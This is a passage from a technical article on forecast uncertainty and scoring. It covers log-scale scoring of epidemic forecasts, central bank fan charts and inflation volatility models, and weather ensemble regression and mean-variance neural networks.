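The baseline's problem depends on the offset a in ln(x + a). With an offset of 1, an interval from 0 to 2,000 cases has a width of 7.6 on the log scale, while one from 500 to 2,000 has a width of 1.4. The offset also determines how much weight small outbreaks get. The next table gives the log error of a point forecast under four offsets. The largest offset, which Bosse and colleagues used as an extreme case, is ten times the median number of weekly cases.

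| Offset | Forecast 0, outcome 1 | Forecast 10, outcome 20 | Forecast 1,000, outcome 2,000 | Forecast 100,000, outcome 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 101,630 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

With the smallest offset, the penalty for missing one case is ten times the penalty for missing 100,000, and in the European data the smallest locations had the most weight. With the largest offset, the function is almost linear over most counts, so the weights resemble those of the untransformed score. As a rule of thumb, the offset matters little for counts more than five times its size.

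Bosse and colleagues suggest plotting the average score by location for several offsets and choosing the one whose weights match the user's preferences. The variance function can also guide the choice. For the negative binomial distribution used above,

μ + μ²/10 = [(μ + 5)² − 25] / 10,

so the standard deviation is almost proportional to μ + 5, and ln(x + 5) has just the slope needed to cancel it. A perfect forecaster's expected score is then about 0.17 at a mean of 10 and 0.18 at 1,000, compared with 0.25 and 0.18 for the plain logarithm. The slight overcorrection in the European data suggests that an offset somewhat above 1 might have evened out those scores too. Whatever the reason for the choice, organisers should announce the offset before the forecasts arrive, since one picked afterwards could favour a particular model.

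### The log score and the scaled CRPS

The difference between two forecasters' log scores stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation g of the outcome. The transformation divides each forecaster's predictive density at the observed value y by the slope g′(y), which is the same for every forecaster. For example, if two forecasters give an observed count of 100 cases densities of 0.002 and 0.001, their densities for ln 100 are 0.2 and 0.1. Both log scores change by ln 100, so they still differ by ln 2.

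The hubs have practical reasons not to use the log score. It needs a density, which quantiles do not determine, and the evaluator would have to guess the shape of the tail beyond the outermost quantiles. This would happen often, because with more than 50 states and territories, even a calibrated forecaster has about one outcome a week outside the 98% intervals. These outcomes weigh heavily in an average log score. In the 2016–17 influenza competition, two models with fairly accurate central values had good CRPS and WIS but exceptionally poor log scores because their tails were too thin.

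Bracher and colleagues also argue that decision-makers should care about how far a forecast is from the outcome, which the log score does not measure. In their example, one forecast has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, another has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and the outcome is 190. The first forecast gets a slightly better log score (9.37 against 9.69) because it gave 190 a little more probability. The second gets a better WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles were closer to 190. If the forecasts were for hospital beds, a planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds with the second forecast and 118 with the first.

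Bolin and Wallin's scaled CRPS, published in 2023, is sensitive to distance but treats forecasts of different spreads more equally. Written as a penalty, with X and X′ as independent draws from the forecast, it is

SCRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|.

The first term measures the error relative to the stated spread, and the second penalizes large spreads, which the first term alone would reward. A perfect forecaster's expected score, 1 + ½ ln E|X − X′|, still rises with the level, but the penalty for a given mistake does not. For normal forecasts, stating half the true standard deviation adds 0.23 to the expected score at every level. Under the ordinary CRPS, the same mistake adds 0.2 at a mean of 10 and 14.5 at a mean of 1,000 in the negative binomial example.

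Bosse and colleagues object that the scaled CRPS is not a relative error and has no simple interpretation. It penalizes a 10% error more in a country with a narrow forecast than in one with a wide forecast, whereas on the log scale a point forecast that is 10% off scores about 0.1 in every country. The scaled CRPS also cannot score point forecasts, because their spread is zero.

### Which outbreaks should count most

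Bracher and colleagues defend scoring forecasts on raw counts. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, although the relative error is the same. Large outbreaks fill hospitals, so an evaluation for public health should focus on them. They add that the mean absolute percentage error encourages forecasters to report a value that is neither the median nor the mean. This objection does not apply to log-scale scores, under which the best point forecast is still the median.

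Bosse and colleagues reply that absolute scores give little weight to increases from low counts, which decision-makers may especially want to foresee. They recommend the log scale as a supplement to absolute scores and suggest that users could also combine scores from several scales with explicit weights.

The two positions partly serve different purposes. A hospital planner who wants to know how many beds the forecasts would have misallocated needs absolute errors. Someone choosing a model for next winter needs evidence of skill, and absolute errors depend mostly on a few peak weeks in a few large places, which is a small sample. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the standard deviation of its influenza models' scores was often larger than the mean, and warns that the averages are sensitive to outliers. The log scale therefore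 has an advantage for choosing a model, even if large outbreaks matter most, provided that skill at low counts carries over to high ones. Where it does not, evaluators should look at large forecasts separately.

Recent evaluations use different scales. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* scored log-transformed admissions, and the ensemble beat 27 of 28 individual models. The evaluation excluded national forecasts because of their size, although on a log scale the nation would have counted about as much as a state. Frutos and colleagues, also mostly at CDC, used plain counts for the same programme but reported national and state results separately. At both levels and in all three seasons, at least one ensemble that weighted models by their recent WIS beat the unweighted ensemble, but not always the same one.

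CDC also describes comparing geometric means of the WIS. Its description suggests that it took these means over individual forecasts. If so, they have the flaw described earlier, because taking a geometric mean is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the scores. Delphi also lists a geometric mean, alongside the ordinary mean and a mean per 100,000 people. Its conclusions depended on which mean it used. None of the group's other models would have improved on the average WIS of its submitted forecasts, but one would have been about 10% better after adjustment for population.

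Dividing by population removes the effect of a country's size but not the effect of the epidemic's phase. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (2026), the WIS per person for influenza rose until the peak in late December and then fell. Delphi found scores about twice as bad around the peak as before or after it. But it defined the peak as the period between the first and last weeks with at least half the season's maximum. That maximum is known only after the season ends, so part of the difference may come from selecting weeks by their outcome.

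Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, kept plain counts for the European hub but analysed each country separately, and cases separately from deaths. Some ensembles were available mainly in quiet periods, when the WIS is low, so the researchers compared each pair of ensembles only on the dates both had covered. Performance typically improved most as ensembles grew from two to four models, while selecting the models that had recently performed best brought no clear gain. Using shared dates makes the comparisons fair, but the weeks with the most cases still dominate each average score.

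Even on the log scale, some targets are harder to predict than others. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* (2025) scored 181,851 log-transformed predictions from 47 models in the European hub. Some types of model seemed to perform better than others, but after adjusting for country, time, forecast horizon and the state of the epidemic, the researchers found little systematic difference between the types and only a slight advantage for models built for a single location.

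## Inflation and economic growth: does uncertainty follow the level or the period?

Epidemic forecast errors clearly grow with the number of cases predicted, but the pattern is harder to identify for inflation and economic growth. Inflation may be harder to forecast when forecasters expect it to be high, or in turbulent periods, whatever they expect. High inflation and turbulence often occur together, but when they don't, the two explanations lead to different forecasts. Soon after an energy crisis, for instance, a forecast of 2% inflation needs a narrow interval if uncertainty follows the level and a wide one if it follows the period.

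### How central banks build fan charts

A fan chart surrounds a central forecast with shaded bands that widen further into the future. The Bank of England published its first in February 1996, and Britton, Fisher and Whitley explained the method two years later in *The Inflation Report projections*. Earlier charts had shown a single band that extended on either side of the forecast by the average absolute error of the past ten years. If errors are normally distributed, such a band contains 57.5% of outcomes, but readers often mistook its edges for upper and lower limits.

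For each future date, the fan chart needs three numbers:

1. The mode, or most likely value, comes from the Bank's models and the judgement of its policymakers.
2. The variance starts from the forecast errors of the previous ten years. Policymakers can raise or lower it.
3. The skew, expressed as the mean minus the mode, shows whether they see greater risks above or below the central forecast.

The distribution is a two-piece normal, which joins the lower half of one bell curve to the upper half of another. With standard deviations σ₁ below the mode and σ₂ above it,

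mean − mode = √(2/π) (σ₂ − σ₁).

If the mode is 2%, σ₁ is 1 point and σ₂ is 1.5 points, the mean is 2.4% and inflation has a 60% chance of exceeding the mode. The edges of each band have equal probability density, so here the 90% band leaves a 4% probability below it and 6% above. An analyst scoring this band should use the pinball loss at the 4% and 94% quantiles, because the usual interval score assumes 5% on each side.

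Unless policymakers intervene, the width of the Bank of England's fan chart at a given horizon depends only on past forecast errors. The fan is then a constant-noise forecast, with the same margin around a prediction of 2% as around one of 8%. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, a review commissioned by the Bank, Bernanke (2024) reports that policymakers seldom changed the width. By then the Bank was basing the width on its errors since 2004, with less weight on those from 2020.

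### The inflation surge of 2021 to 2023

Bernanke compared six central banks' inflation forecasts one year ahead. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| Central bank | 2015–19 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Spring 2021 to autumn 2023 | Last period ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 | 7.2 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 | 7.4 |
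| Sweden | 0.38 | 1.12 | 5.01 | 13.2 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 | 7.5 |
| Norway | 1.02 | 0.71 | 3.63 | 3.6 |
| New Zealand | 0.65 | 0.46 | 4.22 | 6.5 |

A 90% interval built from the Bank of England's 2015–19 errors alone would have had a margin of 1.05 points. In the last period, it would have covered about 18% of outcomes even if the errors had been normal with mean zero. The Bank's actual fans were wider because they drew on a longer record.

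Pooling errors from turbulent and calm periods then makes the intervals too wide for calmer years. The comparison covers 31 quarters for the Bank of England, and the last ten account for 95% of the total squared error. The pooled root mean squared error is 2.7 points, which gives a 90% margin of 4.4 points. If errors returned to their 2015–19 size, this interval would be about four times as wide as necessary.

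UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 points above forecasts from mid-2021, according to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). Because those forecasts were about 3% or less, a model with wider intervals at higher forecast levels would have given narrow intervals just before some of the largest errors in the Bank's record. Sorting the errors by actual inflation would suggest strong level-dependence, but this runs into the forecaster's dilemma, since selecting periods of high inflation also tends to select forecasts that were too low. A model that widens intervals after large errors would also have given intervals that were too narrow at the start of the surge, because few large errors had yet occurred.

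In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) tested the Bank's fans from 2004 onwards for uniform PIT values. Despite the surge, the inflation fans passed all three versions of a joint test across horizons, while the fans for gross domestic product (GDP) failed two. Passing is weak evidence of conditional calibration, because calm and turbulent years can offset each other and the tests have little power when forecast errors overlap in time.

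### What the Bank of England has changed

Bernanke recommended abolishing the fan charts. Past errors were a defensible starting point, but the policymakers' adjustments had little basis in data and gave "a false sense of precision". The separate fans for inflation, growth and unemployment were also inconsistent with each other. He proposed publishing the record of past errors instead, along with scenarios showing what would happen under different assumptions.

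The Bank adopted part of this advice. It kept the fans "for now" but stopped adjusting them by judgement, and policymakers now describe the balance of risks in words (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025, *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*). In the Bank's July 2026 *Monetary Policy Report*, the fan widths come from forecast errors between 2004 and mid-2025, excluding those made during the pandemic. The fans therefore still assume the same amount of noise at every forecast level and in every period.

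Scenarios now have a larger role. In 2026 the Bank published a forecast round with no central forecast, for the first time since May 2020, when a single illustrative scenario replaced both the forecast and its fan (Taylor, *Central reservations*). The central forecast returned in July, with 2.6% inflation for the third quarter of 2027, compared with 2.4% in a milder scenario and 4.1% in an adverse one. By the time of the Bank of England's November 2026 *Monetary Policy Report*, energy prices had risen further and the Bank expected inflation of about 5% in mid-2027. The July scenarios had no stated probabilities, so nobody can say whether they were overconfident, calculate their coverage or compare them with fans on a proper score.

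### Is high inflation harder to predict?

Milton Friedman argued in his 1976 Nobel lecture that high inflation tends to be variable, because a burst of inflation creates political pressure to fight it and policy then swings from one direction to the other. In Laurence Ball's 1992 formal model of this idea, all policymakers want to keep inflation low when it is already low, so the public knows what to expect. When inflation is high, some policymakers would accept a recession to reduce it and others would not. The public doesn't know which kind will be in charge, so future inflation is more uncertain.

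Ball's mechanism starts once inflation is high, so the unexpected rise in inflation in 2021 does not contradict it. The Bank's medium-term inflation forecasts were repeatedly too low after 2022, which is consistent with the mechanism. But the energy shock, disrupted supply chains and a tight labour market could have caused those errors even if the inflation level had no effect on uncertainty.

### Engle's ARCH model

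Robert Engle's model of UK inflation, published in 1982, ties uncertainty to the period. He called it autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity, or ARCH. The variance of the next error, h(t), depends on recent squared errors:

h(t) = α₀ + α₁ e(t − 1)² + … + αₚ e(t − p)².

Engle used quarterly data from 1958 to 1977 and gave declining weights to the last four errors. With quarterly inflation in percentage points, the estimate was

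h(t) = 0.14 + 0.955 [0.4 e(t − 1)² + 0.3 e(t − 2)² + 0.2 e(t − 3)² + 0.1 e(t − 4)²].

After four errors of half a point, the standard deviation for the next quarter is 0.62 points. If the latest of the four errors is 2 points instead, the standard deviation is 1.35 points. It falls to 1.21 points a quarter later if the next error is half a point. Engle's estimated standard deviation rose from about 0.6 points in the late 1960s to 1.5 points in the mid-1970s.

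The variance equation does not include the forecast level, so after the same recent errors, the interval is equally wide around a forecast of 1% and one of 5%. An unexpected fall in inflation also widens the interval as much as an unexpected rise of the same size. In a model whose variance increases with the level, the interval would narrow after inflation fell.

The test for ARCH is Koenker's version of the Breusch-Pagan test with the p previous squared residuals in place of the forecast level. With four lags, Engle obtained a test statistic of 15.2, well above the 5% critical value of 9.5.

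A significant result does not rule out level-dependence, because inflation, like wind speed, changes slowly enough for level-dependent errors to cluster in time. Cases where inflation was high but steady provide better evidence. In 1983, Engle applied the model to the United States and found that inflation was much higher in the 1970s than in the 1960s but only slightly less predictable. It had been far less predictable in the late 1940s and early 1950s.

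### Stochastic volatility and forecast revisions

In an ARCH model, past errors determine the variance exactly. Stochastic volatility models give the variance random shocks of its own, for example by letting its logarithm follow a random walk:

ln h(t) = ln h(t − 1) + random shock.

The analyst cannot observe h and has to infer it from the size of the errors.

Both kinds of model react slowly if they use only long-range errors, because a forecaster does not know the error of a one-year-ahead forecast until a year later. Ankargren (2020), in *Time-Varying Macroeconomic Forecast Uncertainty*, uses a faster signal for the forecasts of Sweden's National Institute of Economic Research. The error of a forecast made h quarters ahead is the sum of h revisions and the error of the final estimate made during the target quarter:

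error = revision 1 + … + revision h + final error.

Large revisions can therefore widen the intervals before the outcome is known.

Ankargren tested the method on Swedish growth and unemployment from 2014 to 2019. For growth, normal intervals with constant variance covered too many outcomes, probably because errors from the 2008–09 financial crisis widened the intervals in calmer years. Intervals with changing variance had coverage much closer to the stated probabilities. Their advantage over a constant t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, was less clear. A t distribution can fit the pooled errors from calm and turbulent periods well on average but still give intervals of the wrong width in each.

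### Growth-at-risk

For economic growth, Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone proposed a different link between level and spread in *Vulnerable Growth* (2019). They used quantile regression, which fits a separate line for each quantile by minimising the pinball loss. With x for an index of financial stress and g for current growth, the quantile with probability u is

Q(u) = a(u) + b(u) x + c(u) g.

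If b(u) is the same for every u, financial stress shifts the whole distribution without changing its spread. Adrian and colleagues found that tighter financial conditions in the United States sharply lowered the bottom quantiles of future growth but barely moved the top ones. The table uses invented coefficients to show the effect on annual growth.

| Financial stress | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Width of 90% interval |
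|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 6 points |
| 1 | −3.0% | 1.8% | 5.0% | 8 points |
| 2 | −5.0% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 10 points |

Growth forecasts are more uncertain when expected growth is low. This is the opposite of the pattern for rivers, sales and epidemics, so a model that widened the intervals at high forecast levels would make them too wide in booms and too narrow before recessions. Adrian and colleagues fitted a skewed t distribution to four of the estimated quantiles to obtain a full distribution.

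Financial stress may both lower expected growth and widen the spread, so the finding does not prove that low expected growth causes uncertainty. The median alone is enough to predict the spread in the table, but current growth also affects the forecast in the full equation. Two forecasts of 1.1% could therefore come with different amounts of financial stress and need different intervals.

Aikman and colleagues applied the same method to UK inflation, with predictors that include expected inflation, oil prices and the tightness of the labour market. Expected inflation had an especially large effect on the upper tail, so the spread of their forecasts grows with it. This supports Friedman's claim, but the data run from 1990 to 2024 and contain only one large surge in inflation, so the estimate may depend heavily on that episode.

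### The replies to growth-at-risk

Mikkel Plagborg-Møller, Lucrezia Reichlin, Giovanni Ricco and Thomas Hasenzagl challenged the growth-at-risk results in *When Is Growth at Risk?* (2020). They examined many economic and financial predictors and found little information in them about the distribution of future growth beyond its mean. Estimates of how the spread, skewness and tails change were very imprecise, and no predictor gave reliable advance warning of tail risk. The spread may still vary, but there is too little evidence to say how.

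Christian Brownlees and André Souza tested the method out of sample in 24 countries in *Backtesting Global Growth-at-Risk* (2021). Their main rival to quantile regression was GARCH, an extension of ARCH that Tim Bollerslev published in 1986. Its simplest form adds the previous variance to the equation:

h(t) = ω + α e(t − 1)² + β h(t − 1).

This model uses no financial data, yet its forecasts of the lower tail were about as accurate as those from quantile regression, if anything slightly better. Recent errors may therefore contain most of the usable information about how the spread of growth changes.

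The UK results of Aikman and colleagues are mixed too. Their quantile regressions for GDP failed all three joint calibration tests. They conclude that these regressions still beat the Bank's fan charts in the tails. But the test statistics for the two tails together are −1.0, −1.3 and −1.2 at horizons of one, two and three years, and if these are ordinary t-statistics, none is close to the usual threshold of −1.96. For inflation, the fan charts were more accurate at almost every horizon, probably because they also drew on the judgement of policymakers and staff.

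### How to separate level from period

The two explanations agree in most situations, so the evidence has to come from the last two rows of this table.

| Forecast inflation | Recent errors | Interval if the level matters | Interval if the period matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Small | Narrow | Narrow |
| High | Large | Wide | Wide |
| Low | Large (after a shock) | Narrow | Wide |
| High | Small (steady high inflation) | Wide | Narrow |

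A regression can use all four situations together:

e² = a + b m + c v + noise,

where e is the forecast error, m the forecast level and v the average of recent squared errors. If b is positive and c is zero, the level explains the spread. If b is zero and c is positive, the period does. For growth, Adrian and colleagues' finding suggests a negative b. A forecaster who wants to use the fitted values as variances must also make sure they stay positive, for example by modelling the logarithm of the variance.

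Three details can change the answer:

- **Timing.** The average v may include only errors known when the forecaster issued the forecast. Errors at shorter horizons arrive sooner. The Bank of England's one-quarter-ahead root mean squared error for inflation rose from 0.20 points in 2015–19 to 1.23 in the surge, so it also contains a signal.
- **Bias.** Squared errors also grow with bias, so the analyst should check the average error in each period as well as at each level.
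- **Horizon.** In Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, a plausible 80% interval for German growth in mid-September is ±0.35 points for the current year and ±2 points for the next. Pooling the horizons without allowing for this difference could hide any effect of level or period.

Glocker and Kaniovski (2025), in *Enhancing Macroeconomic Forecasts with Uncertainty-Informed Intervals*, show how to turn such a regression into intervals. They regress the squared errors of Austrian forecasts on how hard firms find it to predict their own business. With ζ for this survey indicator and σ² for the average squared error at the same horizon and time of year, the interval is

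forecast ± k √(σ² + β (ζ − average ζ)),

where k sets the stated probability. They found a significant relationship. But the regression leaves out the forecast level, so if firms are more uncertain when forecasters expect weak growth, β may partly reflect the level. Adding m to the equation would test this.

The analyst should then compare four models out of sample, using only the data available before each forecast. One model has a constant variance, and in the others the variance depends on the level, on recent errors, or on both. The average log score or interval score over the following outcomes shows which variance function predicts best. Adding uninformative predictors will usually make the score worse.

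### Why a few dozen errors often cannot decide

Suppose half of all forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the other half 1.5 points. An interval of constant width that covers 90% of all outcomes would cover 96% in the first group and 84% in the second. Yet with 20 independent errors in each group, a standard test for equal variances detects the difference only 42% of the time. An 80% chance of detection requires almost 100 errors in total.

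Distinguishing the effect of the level from that of the period takes even more errors. If the forecast level and recent error size have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − 0.8²), or 2.8, times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated, so about 270 errors are needed instead of 100. With a correlation of 0.9, about 500 are needed.

Out-of-sample scores have the same problem. In the same example, a forecaster who knows both standard deviations beats the constant-noise forecast by an average of 0.040 in log score. With 40 independent errors, this difference has a standard error of 0.043. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error at about 185 errors, and real forecasters also have to estimate the standard deviations. Comparing a level model with a period model is harder still, because the two will often give similar intervals.

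Economic datasets contain fewer independent errors than their size suggests. Krüger and Plett have 1,307 forecasts of German growth, but these cover only about 32 years, and an unexpected recession affects every forecast for the year it occurs. Because the data are too scarce for a more elaborate model, they let the error distribution depend on the horizon but hold it constant over time. Glocker and Kaniovski have 192 errors, eight from each of 24 years of forecasting, and the unexplained parts of the squared errors often have correlations above 0.9. If every pair within a year had a correlation of 0.9, the average of the 192 squared errors would be about as precise as the average of 26 independent ones.

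Data from more countries add limited independent evidence, because global shocks hit many countries at once. The six central banks in Bernanke's comparison all made their largest errors in the same ten quarters. Longer histories add independent episodes, but they also span changes in policy and forecasting methods that may have altered the variance function.

Forecasters who cannot decide between the models can combine them. Suppose that after a shock the level model gives a standard deviation of 1 point, the period model gives 2, and both seem equally plausible. An equal mixture of the two normal distributions has a 90% interval of ±2.6 points, compared with ±1.6 for the level model and ±3.3 for the period model. The mixture's interval covers 99% of outcomes if the level model is right and 81% if the period model is right. The level model's interval covers only 59% if the period model is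 right.

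## Weather and machine-learning models trained to predict their own spread

Weather services have a more direct signal of changing uncertainty than economic forecasters, who have to infer it from a few dozen past errors. The runs of a weather ensemble start from slightly different conditions and tend to disagree more when the weather is harder to predict. A simple regression can turn this disagreement into a forecast spread, and neural networks can learn to predict a spread from their inputs.

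### Nonhomogeneous regression for temperature

Weather services have long corrected their models by regressing past observations on past forecasts. In the basic version, which *Spatial forecast postprocessing* (2022) describes, the result is a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the ensemble mean and whose variance is constant. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, let the variance change too. With x̄ for the ensemble mean and S² for the ensemble variance,

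mean = a + b x̄ and variance = c + d S²,

where c and d cannot be negative. (Their full version gives each run its own weight in the mean.) Meteorologists call this nonhomogeneous Gaussian regression, or ensemble model output statistics (EMOS). The constant c covers errors that all the runs share, and d rescales their disagreement. If the disagreement contains no information about the errors, d comes out close to zero and the forecast has constant noise again.

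For pressure forecasts in the Pacific Northwest, the correlation between ensemble variance and squared error was 0.33. With normal errors, the correlation could not exceed 0.58, rather than 1, even for a forecaster who knew the true variance of every case, because a squared error is a very noisy measure of variance.

The table shows the calculation for two temperature forecasts, using the invented coefficients a = 0.5, b = 0.95, c = 1.45 and d = 1.2. The ensemble variance is the average squared distance from the ensemble mean.

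| Five runs (°C) | Ensemble mean and variance | Forecast mean | Forecast standard deviation | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, 19, 20, 21, 23 | 20 and 4 | 19.5°C | 2.50°C | 15.4 to 23.6°C |
| 19, 20, 20, 20, 21 | 20 and 0.4 | 19.5°C | 1.39°C | 17.2 to 21.8°C |

The regression increases the ensemble's standard deviation by 25% on the first day and by 120% on the second, when the runs agree closely and c makes up most of the variance. It can also narrow the spread. At Hope Airport in British Columbia, the five runs for one day in May 2000 ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars, a range that should contain the outcome two times in three. The regression's interval with the same stated probability ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9. The regression's interval was narrower than the ensemble's range in about 28% of the pressure forecasts.

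Both forecasts in the table have the same level, so the spread here depends on the ensemble, not the level. If errors also grew with temperature for a reason the runs did not reflect, coverage would still be wrong at some levels until the forecaster added the forecast mean to the variance equation.

Forecasters can also estimate uncertainty from both the ensemble and recent errors, which provided most of the information in the economic models. Möller and Groß (2019), in *Probabilistic Temperature Forecasting with a Heteroscedastic Autoregressive Ensemble Postprocessing model*, set the standard deviation to a weighted average of two estimates, one from each run's past errors and one from the current disagreement between runs. In 12 years of German temperature data, their method improved forecasts most at horizons beyond 24 hours.

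### Rainfall: a spread that rises with the amount

A forecast of heavy rain is almost always less certain, in millimetres, than a forecast of light rain, whereas a forecast of 25°C need not be less certain than one of 5°C. Suppose a shower that drops 20 mm has a 10% chance of passing over a rain gauge. The expected rainfall is 2 mm and the standard deviation is 6 mm. If the shower drops 40 mm, these double to 4 mm and 12 mm. If it drops 20 mm but the chance of a hit doubles to 20%, the expected rainfall is again 4 mm, but the standard deviation is 8 mm. As with river flow, a normal curve would allow negative values, giving a 37% chance of negative rain for the first shower.

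*Radar Maxima* (Hess, 2025) gives an example from one hour on 27 June 2024, when the German weather service's ensemble mean peaked at 18.2 mm of rain while radar measured up to 92.3 mm. Individual runs can produce rain that heavy, but each puts the storm in a different place, so averaging them gives a much lower peak.

Hess therefore forecasts something more predictable, the rainfall exceeded in only 5% of the area within 40 km of a weather station. A linear regression first predicts this amount, m. For each threshold t, a logistic regression then gives the probability of exceeding it:

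P(Y > t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + βm))).

Because α and β can differ between thresholds, the distribution doesn't have to follow a standard shape, and its spread can grow with m. The final probabilities depend only on the predicted amount, whereas the variance in the temperature regression depends only on the ensemble variance.

Ensemble variance is also harder to use for rain. Many forecasters model the logarithm of the standard deviation, which keeps the result positive:

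ln σ = γ₀ + γ₁ ln(ensemble standard deviation).

If every run in an ensemble predicts no precipitation, the ensemble standard deviation is zero, so its logarithm is undefined. *Fine-Tuning Nonhomogeneous Regression for Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts*, by Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues, discusses such unanimous predictions.

### Fitting by CRPS or by likelihood

The forecaster chooses the coefficients that give the best average score on past cases. Maximum likelihood minimises the log score, while Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues minimised the CRPS. If the assumed distribution is right, both methods approach the true coefficients as the number of cases grows. Maximum likelihood needs slightly fewer cases, as Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) confirmed by simulation in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*. For normal errors with constant variance,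 minimising the CRPS takes about 5% more cases than maximum likelihood to estimate the mean equally well, and about 24% more for the standard deviation.

The methods part ways when the assumed distribution is wrong. Suppose the forecast is a normal curve with the right mean and one standard deviation σ for all cases. With ε for the residual, likelihood chooses the σ at which

average of ε²/σ² = 1.

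The CRPS condition follows from a derivative that Camporeale (2018) gives in *Accuracy-Reliability Cost Function for Empirical Variance Estimation*:

average of exp(−ε²/(2σ²)) = 1/√2.

A residual of 10σ counts four times as much as one of 5σ in the first average, but both contribute almost nothing to the second, so the size of an extreme error hardly affects it.

Suppose temperature errors have a standard deviation of 2°C on 90% of days and 6°C on the other 10%, and nobody can tell the days apart in advance. The pooled errors then have heavier tails than any normal curve.

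| Fitted by | Standard deviation | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Coverage of 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 2.68°C | 59% | 93% | 97% |
| CRPS | 2.25°C | 52% | 89% | 96% |

Fitting by maximum likelihood widens the whole forecast distribution to account for rare large errors, while fitting by minimum CRPS describes ordinary days well but underestimates the probability of those errors.

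Real temperature forecasts behave similarly. In the Pacific Northwest, Gneiting and colleagues found that 66.7% prediction intervals covered 72.7% of outcomes after a likelihood fit and 68.6% after a CRPS fit, with average widths of 5.9 and 5.4 degrees. The likelihood fit also had a slightly worse log score on the test data, although it was trained to minimise that score. For day-ahead temperatures at an Alpine site, Gebetsberger and colleagues found a hump in the PIT histogram after both fits. The CRPS fit had a smaller hump but extra peaks near 0.05 and 0.95, where the normal curve's tails were too thin.

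Replacing the normal distribution with a Student's t, which has adjustable tails, made the histograms much flatter and the two fits almost identical. Fitting a model both ways is therefore an easy check on the shape of the assumed distribution, because a clear difference between the estimates suggests that the shape is wrong.

Ease of computation also affects the choice between minimum CRPS and maximum likelihood. Some distributions have no simple formula for the CRPS, and in *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed* (2015), minimising it numerically took so long that the model was also fitted by maximum likelihood. Minimum CRPS is still common in meteorology. *COBASE* (2025), for instance, uses it in the first step of a method that links forecasts across variables and places.

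### Why a large variance weakens the correction of the mean

A mean-variance network is a neural network with two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ². David Nix and Andreas Weigend described the approach in 1994. Training usually minimises the log score of a normal distribution, which for one case, apart from a constant, is

loss = ½ [ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²].

Training changes each output in small steps proportional to the slope of the loss:

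slope for μ = −(y − μ)/σ²

slope for σ² = ½ [σ² − (y − μ)²]/σ⁴.

The problem is in the first slope, which shrinks as σ grows. If the predicted mean is 4 degrees too low, the upward push on μ is 4 when σ is 1, 1 when σ is 2, and only 0.25 when σ is 4. The second slope pushes σ² towards the squared error. Once σ² equals the squared error, the push on the mean is 1 divided by the size of the error, so a 4-degree error produces a quarter of the push of a 1-degree error. With ordinary squared error as the loss, it would produce four times the push of a 1-degree error.

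Early in training, a network may make large errors on some cases because it hasn't yet learned a pattern, such as sea breezes on summer afternoons. It can reduce its loss quickly by predicting a larger variance for those cases. That weakens the training signal for learning the pattern, and the network may end up with an inaccurate mean and an inflated variance.

Giving noisy cases less weight, in inverse proportion to their variance, is statistically efficient when the variances are right, as Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Static Uncertainty*. If two thermometers have error standard deviations of 1 and 4 degrees, their plain average has an error standard deviation of about 2.1 degrees, while the weighted average has one of 0.97. Weighting does harm when the variance used mainly measures what the network has failed to learn. The paper's network carries information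 about recent volatility forward into the forecast period, much like the period models for inflation, and improved accuracy and calibration on nine benchmarks.

Researchers have proposed several remedies, which Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) review in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*:

- **β-NLL** multiplies each case's loss by σ^(2β), which training treats as a fixed weight. With β = 0 nothing changes, with β = 1 the mean learns as it would under squared error, and with β = ½ the push is the error divided by σ.
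- **The "faithful" method** cancels σ² in the slope for the mean and prevents the variance output from influencing the layers that both outputs share.
- **Phased training** fits the mean first and then alternates between the mean and the variance.

### Variances that collapse, and a variance fitted afterwards

A flexible network can also fail in the opposite direction. If it has enough parameters to pass through every training point, the residuals shrink toward zero, and the loss keeps falling as the predicted variance σ² shrinks with them. Suppose errors are 0.1 degrees on the training data but typically 2 degrees on new days. A network that predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 has an average loss of about 198 on the new days, compared with 1.2 if it had predicted 2.

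Camporeale shows that minimizing the CRPS produces miscalibrated forecasts when the variance is fitted separately for each case. The CRPS for a single error is lowest when the stated standard deviation is 1.2 times the size of that error. Every training outcome then lies 0.83 standard deviations from the forecast, so the PIT values are all 0.20 or 0.80. The 90% intervals contain every outcome and the 50% intervals contain none. To avoid this, Camporeale requires the variance to be a smooth function of the inputs and adds a penalty for miscalibration to the CRPS.

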